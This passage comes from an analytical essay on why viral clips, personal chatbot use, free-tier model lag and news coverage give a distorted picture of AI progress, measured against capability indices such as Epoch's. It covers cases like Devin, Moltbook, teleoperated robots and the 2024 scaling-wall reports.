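Devin completed 15% of the tasks that the research lab Answer.AI gave it in early 2025. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* treated this result as a debunking. But Cognition's launch post had already reported that Devin resolved only 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The two sets of tasks were different, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a reader who relied on that score instead of the launch video would have expected roughly what Answer.AI found.

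Devin's score also showed progress, since the previous best was 1.96%. Seventeen months after Devin's launch, GPT-5 solved 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the same benchmark. Brown was right about the video, but anyone who concluded from it that AI could not program was soon proved wrong.

### Humanoid robots

Viewers often can't tell whether AI is controlling a robot. In October 2025, 1X Technologies opened orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for housework. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested one that nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. A person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled it throughout, as Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025) recounts.

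1X's launch video post on X has had 69 million impressions, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Impressions count how often X displayed the post, not how many people watched the video. The text of the post does not mention who or what was controlling the robot, NEO. The video labeled two scenes as autonomous, in which NEO answered the door and put away dishes, and 1X's Bernt Børnich said everything the video portrayed as AI was fully autonomous. Viewers had to infer that a person controlled the robot in the other scenes.

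Remote control has a legitimate purpose, because recordings of a human operator become training data for the robot's AI, but makers rarely mention it. In October 2026, Token Runner checked ten popular videos from six robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as autonomous. One was partly labeled, five had no indication either way, and the tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. Unitree's launch post for its newest robot that month had 14.7 million impressions and no label, although Unitree labels some of its other posts.

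Figure also published a success rate, which is more useful than any of the videos. In September 2026 it reported that its robot succeeded 56% of the time in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% for the same robot without pretraining on videos of people. Figure counted an attempt as failed if a human had to step in for safety. Figure ran the test itself, and the test compares two training methods rather than two dates, so it doesn't show how fast the robot is improving.

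Figure's numbers show how little a clean video would reveal about a robot's reliability. A robot that succeeds at 56% of its chores has a 98% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and one that succeeds at 9% has about a 90% chance in 25 attempts. A film crew could get usable footage of either robot in an afternoon.

Robot failures are just as popular. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that slammed into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and erupted in sparks. Engineers push robots to their limits in training, so falls are normal even for a machine that is improving quickly.

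### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. People soon shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and planning a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Karpathy said it was one of the most incredible things he had seen that resembled a science-fiction takeoff, a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

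The best-known screenshots from Moltbook were poor evidence of what agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher traced the three most viral screenshots about private communication and found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps and the third showed a post that did not exist. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes an exposed database showing that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. The same flaw let humans post as any agent.

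In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) estimated how much of the activity was autonomous. The software behind most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. A person who tells an agent to post breaks the pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, scores 0.25.

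Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the first agents that posted about them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one grew out of the platform's design, and one was unclear.

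Irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved, since an unreliable server could also make an agent post irregularly. Li's other indicators, such as promotional language, showed no link with timing. Li takes this to mean that they measure different kinds of human influence, but it also means that they don't confirm the classification. The best support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were actively running them. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues more cautiously that public data alone cannot distinguish human prompting from autonomy.

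Moltbook also had real activity, though it looked less striking in screenshots. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents and found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. But most conversations were shallow. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Thousands of agents could run on a schedule and respond to one another, which was new at that scale, but they had not shown that they could organize themselves.

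### The car wash question

Shortly after Moltbook's launch, a chatbot failure went viral. A Mastodon user who wanted to wash their car asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). By April, clips of ChatGPT's voice mode giving the same answer were also circulating.

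The voice mode in the clips was from the era of GPT-4o and gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The clips therefore showed roughly what AI could do two years earlier, though many viewers probably assumed that the voice mode was OpenAI's best model. Willison was responding to Karpathy, who observed that the voice mode could get the simplest questions wrong while OpenAI's best coding model spent an hour successfully restructuring an entire program.

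The model's age only partly explains the failure, because much newer models also failed. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models were right every time and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. This may be because Wunderlich used default settings, which leave step-by-step reasoning off for those two successors. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive".

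These results don't follow general capability. GPT-5.2 is more than three points above GPT-5 on Epoch's scale, yet it did far worse. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older budget model, got a perfect score.

The cause seems to be a strong association between short distances and walking. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven openly available models favored each answer. Six favored walking in all six phrasings of the question, and hiding the distance shifted every model toward driving. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving in all six phrasings, but it was right only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording. A question whose result depends this much on phrasing is not a reliable measure.

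In July, OpenAI replaced the old voice mode with GPT-Live, which passes harder questions to GPT-5.5. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 45.3% to 84.2%, and the score on a test of finding obscure facts online rose from 0.7% to 75.2%.

Someone who followed voice mode only through viral clips would have seen the same sort of mistake in April and July, and missed one of the largest improvements the product ever had. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, a TikTok creator known as Husk asked the new voice model how many times the letter *e* appears in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four. This is probably because the voice model handles easy-looking questions itself rather than passing them on.

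### Why pictures spread more easily than proofs

Anyone can judge a picture of a six-fingered hand or a video of a falling robot within a second or two, and share the joke without explaining it. But checking a mathematical proof or a rewritten program can take a specialist hours, and an hour of successful programming is dull to watch.

Viral content and capability measures mostly cover different subjects. METR's time horizon and much of the Epoch Capabilities Index cover coding and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. Viral clips are mostly about images, video, robots and trick questions. Someone who follows AI every day through viral clips could still see little of the progress that these measures record.

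Image generators can also seem to have stalled when they are still improving. Early ones made obvious mistakes, so every improvement was easy to see. Once their pictures look like photographs, casual viewers can't see further gains, such as following a long list of instructions more accurately. Viewers misread robots when they treat a machine's balance or grip as a sign of how well AI reasons, though a robot can fall over for reasons that have nothing to do with language models.

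No published experiment seems to have shown people viral AI clips and then measured their beliefs about AI's capability or speed of progress, so how much these clips change beliefs is unknown. In April 2026, Axios' *The three realities of AI* described doubters as people who "still see AI as glitchy chatbots and viral fails", but it cited no survey. A cryptocurrency related to Moltbook rose 1,800%, which suggests that the Moltbook screenshots influenced some people quickly, though traders can bet on hype without believing it.

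One poll suggests that viral failures had not persuaded many people that AI was stalling. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, taken weeks after the car wash question spread, only 8% of Americans said AI was developing more slowly than they had expected.

### When a repeated test tracks progress

Repeating the same test over several years can sometimes show a rate of progress, which a single clip can't. In March 2023, a Reddit user posted an AI-generated video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, in which his face warped from frame to frame and the noodles moved impossibly. People have since tried the same scene on successive video models. By May 2025, Google's Veo 3 could produce a stable, lifelike version with sound, although the spaghetti made an unrealistic crunching noise.

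This comparison was informative because the request stayed the same, the dates were known, and the first result left much room for improvement. But it had no units, so it couldn't show whether video models improved faster in 2023 or 2024. It also stops being useful once the clips look real.

Developers can also prepare for a famous test. People have long asked chatbots how many times *r* appears in "strawberry", and most models now answer correctly. Gizmodo asks whether they can count the letters or have learned this particular answer. Changing the word is a simple check, and Husk's "seventeen" served as one. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks argues for similar reasons that fixing one kind of failure tells us nothing about others. That goes too far if the fix comes from better reasoning in general, but it is a sensible warning about any single question.

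Repeated tests also need several attempts per model, because a screenshot of one attempt can misrepresent how a model usually answers. When Wunderlich asked each of the 53 models once, 11 answered correctly, but only five of those were right in all ten later attempts. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong all ten times. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong the first time and then right six times out of ten.

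*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) expands the joke into a test of 1,145 questions, each with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed, much as users share only the funniest mistakes, but they state this openly and warn that the test does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The best of the 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked about the hidden fact without the distracting details, models that had failed could often answer correctly, so in those cases they had the knowledge but had not applied it.

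The test gives every model the same questions, so its scores can be compared across versions. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% for version 4.6 to 54.8% for version 4.7, and OpenAI's models rose from 41.2% for GPT-5.4 to 45.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's score fell from 23.8% for its older model R1 to 14.4% for V4-Pro. Even a large and consistent set of trick questions measures only one weakness, which can get worse in a company's newer models while they improve at most other things.

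## Judging AI by one's own chatbot

People who use a chatbot every week have better evidence about it than any viral clip. They see its ordinary answers as well as its best and worst, on questions they chose themselves, so they can judge fairly well how useful it is to them. They can judge much less well how fast AI is improving. Their chatbot may run a weaker model than the best available, or an older model may already have answered their questions so well that a newer one has little to add. Many other people formed their opinion of a chatbot months ago and have not tried it since.

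### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy wrote on X about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios quoted the remark in an article that divided the public into power users, doubters and resisters. Karpathy was responding to a quip that people's awe at AI depends entirely on how much they use it to write code. He thought there was some truth in this and gave two reasons.

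People misjudged AI partly because the models they had tried were old or free. Many had used the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025, laughed at its mistakes and let the experience shape their view of AI too much. Those models were a poor guide to the best agents of 2026, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run programs with little help.

The other reason applies even to someone who pays $200 a month for the best models. Karpathy argued that recent gains are concentrated in highly technical work, while search, writing and advice have improved less. This is partly due to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earned a good score is strengthened. It works best when a program can do the scoring, for example by running tests on code. There is no comparable test for a tactful letter. Companies also put most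 of their effort into technical work because it is worth more to business customers.

People who both pay for the best agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research have a very different experience of AI from everyone else. They can give an agent a programming problem that would normally take days or weeks and watch the agent solve it. Karpathy thought this group took AI's capabilities, and how fast they were growing, much more seriously than the people who laughed at voice-mode clips, and that the two groups were talking past each other. He also passed on a suggestion that the agent program OpenClaw had caused such a stir because it was the first time many nontechnical people, who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, had used the latest agents.

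If people misjudge AI progress only because they use old or free models, a subscription would fix that. But if gains are concentrated in technical work, someone who wants recipes and cover letters could pay for the best model and still correctly report little change. Karpathy's post contains no data on either explanation, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of the first.

### How far behind the free version is

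On May 5, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model for all ChatGPT users, including those on the free tier. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes the Instant line as the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". NDTV reported that the full GPT-5.5, released in April, was only for paying customers.

GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the day it became the default, the trend line for the frontier stood at 160.6 and was rising by 14 points a year, so the free model's lag was

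$$\frac{160.6 - 143.6}{14} \approx 1.2 \text{ years,}$$

or about 14 months. The trend had passed 143.6 in February 2025. Allowing for the uncertainty in the model's score, the lag was between 12 and 16 months. Counting from actual models instead of the trend line gives a similar answer, since the first model to score higher was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 13 months earlier.

OpenAI has since changed the free model. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, August 6, 2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for free users that week, with unlimited text chats to follow and a Think button for harder questions. Luna was still the free model in early December, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. The table applies the same calculation to each date, using Epoch AI's scores.

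| Date in 2026 | User | Model | Score | Trend reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Paying | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | March 2026 | under 2 months |
| May 5 | Free | GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | February 2025 | 14 months |
| Early August, before the switch | Free | GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | February 2025 | 17 months |
| Early August, after the switch | Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | January 2026 | 7 months |
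| December 4 | Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | January 2026 | 11 months |

The free tier's lag behind the frontier keeps changing, which distorts the rate of progress that free users see. A constant lag would not, just as a constant delay before release would not. Free users had the same model for three months, then got one that scored 12.7 points higher, slightly more than the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and have had that one ever since. Free users who compared May with December would have estimated AI progress at about 22 points a year, well above the frontier's 14, while those who compared late August with December would have seen none.

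The lags are approximate, partly because Epoch AI uses each model's best score on each benchmark, whatever the thinking setting. Luna's score of 156.2 is probably closer to what a free user gets with the Think button than to the quick answers they get without it. For someone who never presses the button, the August improvement was probably smaller than 12.7 points, and the remaining lag is longer than the table shows.

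The free service also differed from the paid one in ways that a model's score doesn't reflect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June, lists a cap on free use of GPT-5.5 in every five-hour period. It also lists a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 16,000 tokens for free users of Instant, half of what Plus subscribers had. But ChatGPT could automatically switch a difficult request from Instant to the stronger GPT-5.5 Thinking, so some free users may occasionally have had a better model than the one used in the calculation.

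These lags also depend on what the index measures. Its 59 benchmarks include tests of writing and of short factual answers, but far more of them cover coding, mathematics, science and puzzles. A free user in May was 14 months behind on that mixture, but may have been hardly behind at all on a task like wording a birthday message.

### How many people use the best models

In July, Axios reported that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. That is about one in 18, so nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT knows it through the free version. By August, OpenAI counted a billion weekly users.

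Paying does not always buy a better model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* shows that subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, get Luna in chat, as free users do. Plus subscribers can choose GPT-6 and are gradually getting GPT-6.2, but using GPT-6 Astra in ordinary chats requires a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. Free users can use a better model than Luna in Codex, GPT-5.6 Terra, which scores 158.9, but few casual users are likely to look for a stronger model in a programming tool.

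Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Epoch's index, so the best public model then came from a product that few adults had been using. Among all adults, including those who do not use chatbots, about one in five said they were highly confident in their ability to use one.

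Bisaha (2026), in *A handful of American households pay for AI*, put the share of households that pay for AI at 3%, though it was growing. That figure leaves out subscriptions that employers provide, which matter because they go to people especially likely to use AI for work.

Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March survey of about 2,000 adults, half of whom had used AI in the past week. Among employed users on free tiers, 38% used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for their own subscription and 76% among those whose employer provided one. Epoch could not tell whether paid tools lead people to use AI more at work or whether people with demanding work seek out paid tools. Either way, people with better models also tend to use them for different tasks, so Karpathy's two reasons often apply to the same person.

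Many people use AI only lightly. In a survey for Epoch, Ipsos (2026) found that 34% of past-week users had used AI on only one day, and 16% had used it nearly every day. On the day they used it most, 62% had done just one or two quick tasks. A light user might ask a chatbot a few dozen questions between one model release and the next.

### When everyday tasks are saturated

A person's own questions can saturate just as benchmarks do. If a chatbot already answers 97% of someone's questions well, even a perfect successor would improve only three answers in every 100. A person who asks ten questions a week would get one better answer about every three weeks, and might not notice it.

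The user would also need to ask many questions to discover that the old model was imperfect. The chance of getting no bad answers in $n$ questions is $0.97^n$, which is still 40% after 30 questions. It takes 99 questions, or ten weeks at that pace, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A light user who switches from the old model to a perfect one can easily notice no difference.

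How much a new model helps a person depends on how difficult their tasks are. The two invented tests used earlier to explain Epoch's index, with difficulties of 130 and 155, can represent two people's questions. The table shows what each person would have seen when ChatGPT's free model changed in August, assuming the models' scores are accurate.

| Free model | Good answers, easier questions | Good answers, harder questions |
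|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (143.6) | 94% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (156.2) | 99.5% | 56% |

After the same model update, the person with easier questions gets about six more good answers in 100, and the person with harder ones gets 47 more. The first would call the update minor, while the second would say that AI had suddenly become able to do at least half of their work.

Nobody has measured what share of everyday questions chatbots already answer well, and 97% is only an illustration. OpenAI's own tests suggest there was still room to improve on questions where accuracy matters. On financial, medical and legal questions requiring factual detail, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old free model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, they were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. On this test,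 free users gained far more from the August switch to Luna than they would have gained by then paying for Sol.

Many people would still have missed the improvement, because a factual error about tax or medicine looks just like a correct answer to someone who doesn't know the answer. They would have overrated the old model and so had no reason to be impressed by the new one. The apparent saturation in this case is partly an illusion, because the model keeps making mistakes long after users stop noticing them.

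People also adjust their questions to what they think a chatbot can do. Someone might have ten kinds of task, six of which the chatbot does well, and stop asking about the other four after a few failures. If a new model can do nine of the ten, this person won't notice, because the six tasks they still bring to it work as they did before. People who keep trying difficult tasks are more likely to notice when a model improves. According to Axios, Anthropic reported in March that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, although this may be because people who succeed early are the ones who stay and become experienced.

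Saturation differs from the uneven progress that Karpathy described. On a saturated task, the model is already good and has little left to gain. On other tasks, such as writing a eulogy that sounds like the person giving it, a model may stay mediocre from one version to the next. People who use a chatbot for either kind of task would report no change, but a better model could still help the second group a great deal if developers found a way to train for those tasks.

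### Opinions that are out of date

Someone who tried free ChatGPT in May 2026 and then gave up on it was judging a model 14 months behind the frontier trend. By early December, that opinion was seven months old, which put it 21 months behind in total. The trend line, extended to December, is about 25 points above GPT-5.5 Instant, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so even an accurate memory of that model would be a generation out of date.

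It is hard to say how many people are in this position. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. The 40% who had used AI but not regularly include both occasional users and people who tried it once, so only some of them have outdated opinions. In a November 2025 poll from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 26% of adults used AI occasionally in their everyday lives and 38% never did.

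The same polls show that many people return to AI or start using it for the first time. NORC found that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used AI fell from 51% to 38%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. New users have more recent impressions of AI, but little earlier experience to compare them with.

### What light and heavy users believe

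If the model and the task shape people's views as much as Karpathy suggests, paying users should give higher estimates of how fast AI is advancing than free users, and programmers should give the highest. No poll appears to have compared these groups' estimates. Surveys that separate light from heavy users mainly measure trust and habits.

In July 2025, YouGov polled 1,500 US adults and found more trust in AI among those who used it at least three times a week. Of these frequent users, 45% looked for information with AI, compared with 15% of all respondents. Their trust could come from experience, or people who already trusted AI could have become its heaviest users, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

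Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them told Pew that AI would be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Heavy use evidently does not guarantee a favorable view. Heavy users could still believe that AI is moving fast, since a person who expects AI to take their job may well think it is improving quickly.

Karpathy's account of why people disagree is plausible. There is good evidence that the free tier was far behind and that most people's use is light and nontechnical, but almost none that this explains the disagreement. How much it affects what people believe about how fast AI is progressing is unknown. A useful survey would record which model people use, what they use it for and when they last tried something difficult, and then ask them to forecast a specific milestone.

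### What users get right

A person who has used a chatbot for recipes, travel plans and help with emails for a year and seen little change is right about those tasks, whatever a capability index shows. That experience is also a better guide than an advanced mathematics benchmark to some decisions, such as whether to pay for a subscription. Their doubts about AI in general are sometimes right too, since leading models still do poorly on some tests of professional work.

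Chatbot users go wrong when they generalize from their own tasks to AI as a whole. A chatbot's failure to get better at recipes since last year is little evidence about whether AI has become better at finding software vulnerabilities. AI did improve at that this year, with consequences for people who have never heard of the models involved. Programmers, who work in the area where AI has improved fastest, would be just as wrong to assume that law, teaching and nursing are changing at the same pace.

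A person could learn about the rate of progress from their own chatbot by saving 20 questions it gets wrong, with the date and the name of the model, and asking each new model the same questions. Questions the chatbot gets wrong are useful because they leave room for improvement. Repeating them allows a comparison between models on the same scale, which everyday use almost never does.

A list of questions that an old model failed, kept for testing newer ones, should include only questions the old model fails nearly every time. If each question is tried only once, one that the old model usually gets right can end up on the list after an unlucky answer, and the next model will then seem to have improved.

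## News coverage and share prices

Many people who seldom use a chatbot still form a view of AI from headlines and technology share prices. Editors run stories about things readers didn't expect, and share prices move when investors change their minds about future profits. Steady improvement soon stops being surprising, and the most newsworthy claim is then that it has ended. Between August 2024 and August 2025, journalists or investors reacted to an apparent stall or upheaval in AI at least four times. In the year after each episode, the frontier rose by 12 to 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

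### What makes AI news

The frontier usually rises 14 points a year, or about 0.27 points a week, which is too small a change for a news story. Reporters usually write about events, and AI companies supply many of them. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford mapped British coverage of AI in 2018. According to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of the articles followed an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

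*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found an average of 14.7 articles a day, with occasional surges that each had one clear cause. One surge followed the Brazilian launch of Google's chatbot Bard, which people in other countries had been using for months. Another followed new rules from Brazil's electoral court on the use of AI in campaigns. Neither event meant that AI had just become more capable.

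The biggest surge in AI coverage came with ChatGPT's launch in late November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) shows a clear jump in AI articles around that time, and at most outlets between half and three quarters of later articles mentioned ChatGPT by name. But the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been around for months, as Dave Lee pointed out in a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. The launch mainly made it available for anyone to try.

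Surprise also affects which companies get attention. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-monitoring firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025 and found ChatGPT in 36% of them, the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 19% and Google's Gemini in 11%. Gemini models took first place on Epoch's index twice that year, but no DeepSeek model did.

The tone of AI news coverage varies with the sources it cites. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Part of that gap probably reflects the articles' subjects, since an article about a new product is more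 likely to quote the product's makers than an article about biased software is.

### The volume and tone of coverage

Vicsek and colleagues also counted AI articles in the three newspapers from 2010 to 2024. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023. For most of the time between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the newspapers published less about AI than in 2019, yet METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from one model to the other.

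In the year of coverage that the students coded, language about AI falling short of its promises was more common than hype. One 2022 Wall Street Journal headline was "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality". ChatGPT launched five months after that year of coverage ended. According to theGeek's *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI's Future*, Vicsek later said that generative AI had been advanced well before 2022 but had received little press coverage.

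News coverage and capability diverged again in 2025. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyzed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found that coverage peaked in October and January, then declined gradually toward the middle of 2025. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 142.7 to 147.5 between the end of January and June.

Studies disagree about whether press coverage of AI is too favorable. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a more critical approach at three newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil. In Chile, the tone of coverage moved from concern to optimism after ChatGPT's launch, according to *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*.

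*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that much of the variation in tone comes from the habits of the press in each place. Two language models labeled the tone of 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other topics, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33% of AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the others. In the other regions, 13–15% of AI articles and 15–25% of the others were negative.

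North American news coverage of AI was therefore more negative than coverage elsewhere, but North American coverage of other topics was even more negative. The comparison is imperfect because Piper and Pearman drew the articles on other topics from the same keyword search, so many of them probably mention AI in passing.

The tone of news coverage would be a poor guide to the speed of AI progress even if every newspaper had the same habits, because a negative article can imply either fast or slow progress. For example, an article about AI replacing translators and one about a failed AI product are both negative, but only the first implies that AI is improving quickly.

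### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known account of how excitement about a technology rises and falls comes from the research firm Gartner. In 1995 its analyst Jackie Fenn noticed that new technologies tended to attract interest, lose it, and sometimes reappear a year or two later. Fenn drew this as a curve, which Gartner divides into five phases:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product.
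2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The press reports success stories, though many attempts fail. Some companies adopt the technology and many don't.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Experiments disappoint, interest fades and some suppliers go out of business.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Better versions appear and companies learn what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream companies adopt it.

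The curve plots *expectations* against time. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the cycle with Fenn, explained in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* that expectations are people's belief in the technology's future value. To place a technology on the curve, Gartner looks at stock market activity, media mentions and questions from clients. A position in the trough therefore can't confirm what headlines and share prices suggest about AI, because Gartner uses both to determine that position.

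Gartner's hype cycle chart does not measure how well a technology works. In a paper explaining the cycle, Gartner (2003) said a different model, the performance S-curve, covers that. A technology can slide into the trough while its performance improves, as generative AI did. In August 2024 Gartner placed it past the peak and on its way down, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). The best model's score on Epoch's scale rose from 130 at that time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 150 a year later (GPT-5).

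Gartner's curve is not a reliable guide to expectations either. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, published two days before BigDATAwire's article, The Economist tested the curve using years of Gartner's own placements. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement to disappointment to wide adoption. About six in ten of those that reached the disappointment stage never recovered. Cloud computing became widespread without going through that stage. Excitement about carbon nanotubes faded and has not returned.

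Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, checked the model against Gartner's data and found mismatches. AI fits the model badly because the model has a single peak, while newspaper coverage counted by Vicsek and colleagues peaked in 2019 and again, much higher, after ChatGPT. All such tests are rough because nobody can measure expectations precisely and Gartner's analysts use judgment when they place a technology on the cycle.

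### The scaling wall of November 2024

Much of the AI industry had bet on *scaling laws*, the observation that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. On November 9, 2024, The Information published an article headlined "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". Some OpenAI employees who had used or tested the company's next large model, code-named Orion, told The Information that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said Orion might not beat earlier models at coding.

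Two days later, Reuters published *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). The article quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had left to start a rival, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had been one of the earliest advocates of scaling. Three anonymous sources also described delays and disappointing results at the major laboratories.

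On November 13, Bloomberg reported similar trouble at three companies, in an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's target and done badly in late summer on coding questions unlike those in its training. Three people said the next version of Gemini was below Google's internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than it should have been, given its size and cost. The article's two main explanations were that new high-quality text was hard to find and that small improvements might not justify the cost of building and running the models.

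The evidence came mostly from anonymous insiders, with no published test results, but later scores from Epoch AI support their claims. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 8.3 points above the latest GPT-4o, while GPT-4 had scored about 13 points above GPT-3.5. Gemini 2.0 Pro, released the same month, scored only 2.9 points above the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and no higher than Google's smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus.

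Orion, the model released as GPT-4.5, had reached GPT-4's level after only 20% of its training. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) inferred that the remaining 80% was unlikely to add much. The early result proved misleading, because GPT-4.5 ended up 11.4 points above GPT-4, equal to nearly two years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning training.

The claims became stronger as other writers repeated them. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quoted The Information as reporting that some researchers thought Orion was not reliably better than its predecessor at "certain tasks". Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, left out the restriction to certain tasks and concluded that exponential growth in AI might be ending. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by suggesting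 that language models had "hit a ceiling", and TechRadar's headline, *The AI rocketship may be running on fumes*, went further still.

Platformer judged the reports to be technically accurate but easy to misread, and thought that AI was still accelerating. Altman posted that "there is no wall". He was right about AI as a whole, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The reports concerned pretraining, and OpenAI had already released early versions of o1, which improved by a different method. When The Information's article came out, the best public score was o1-mini's 136.6. Exactly a year later it was 150.3, a gain of 13.7 points. Gemini 3 Pro, released nine days after that, increased the gain to 16.4.

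The change of method is clearest in Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, came out less than two months after the disappointing Gemini 2.0 Pro and scored 9 points higher. The November reports were true and important as news about one technique, but many headlines encouraged a much broader conclusion.

### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

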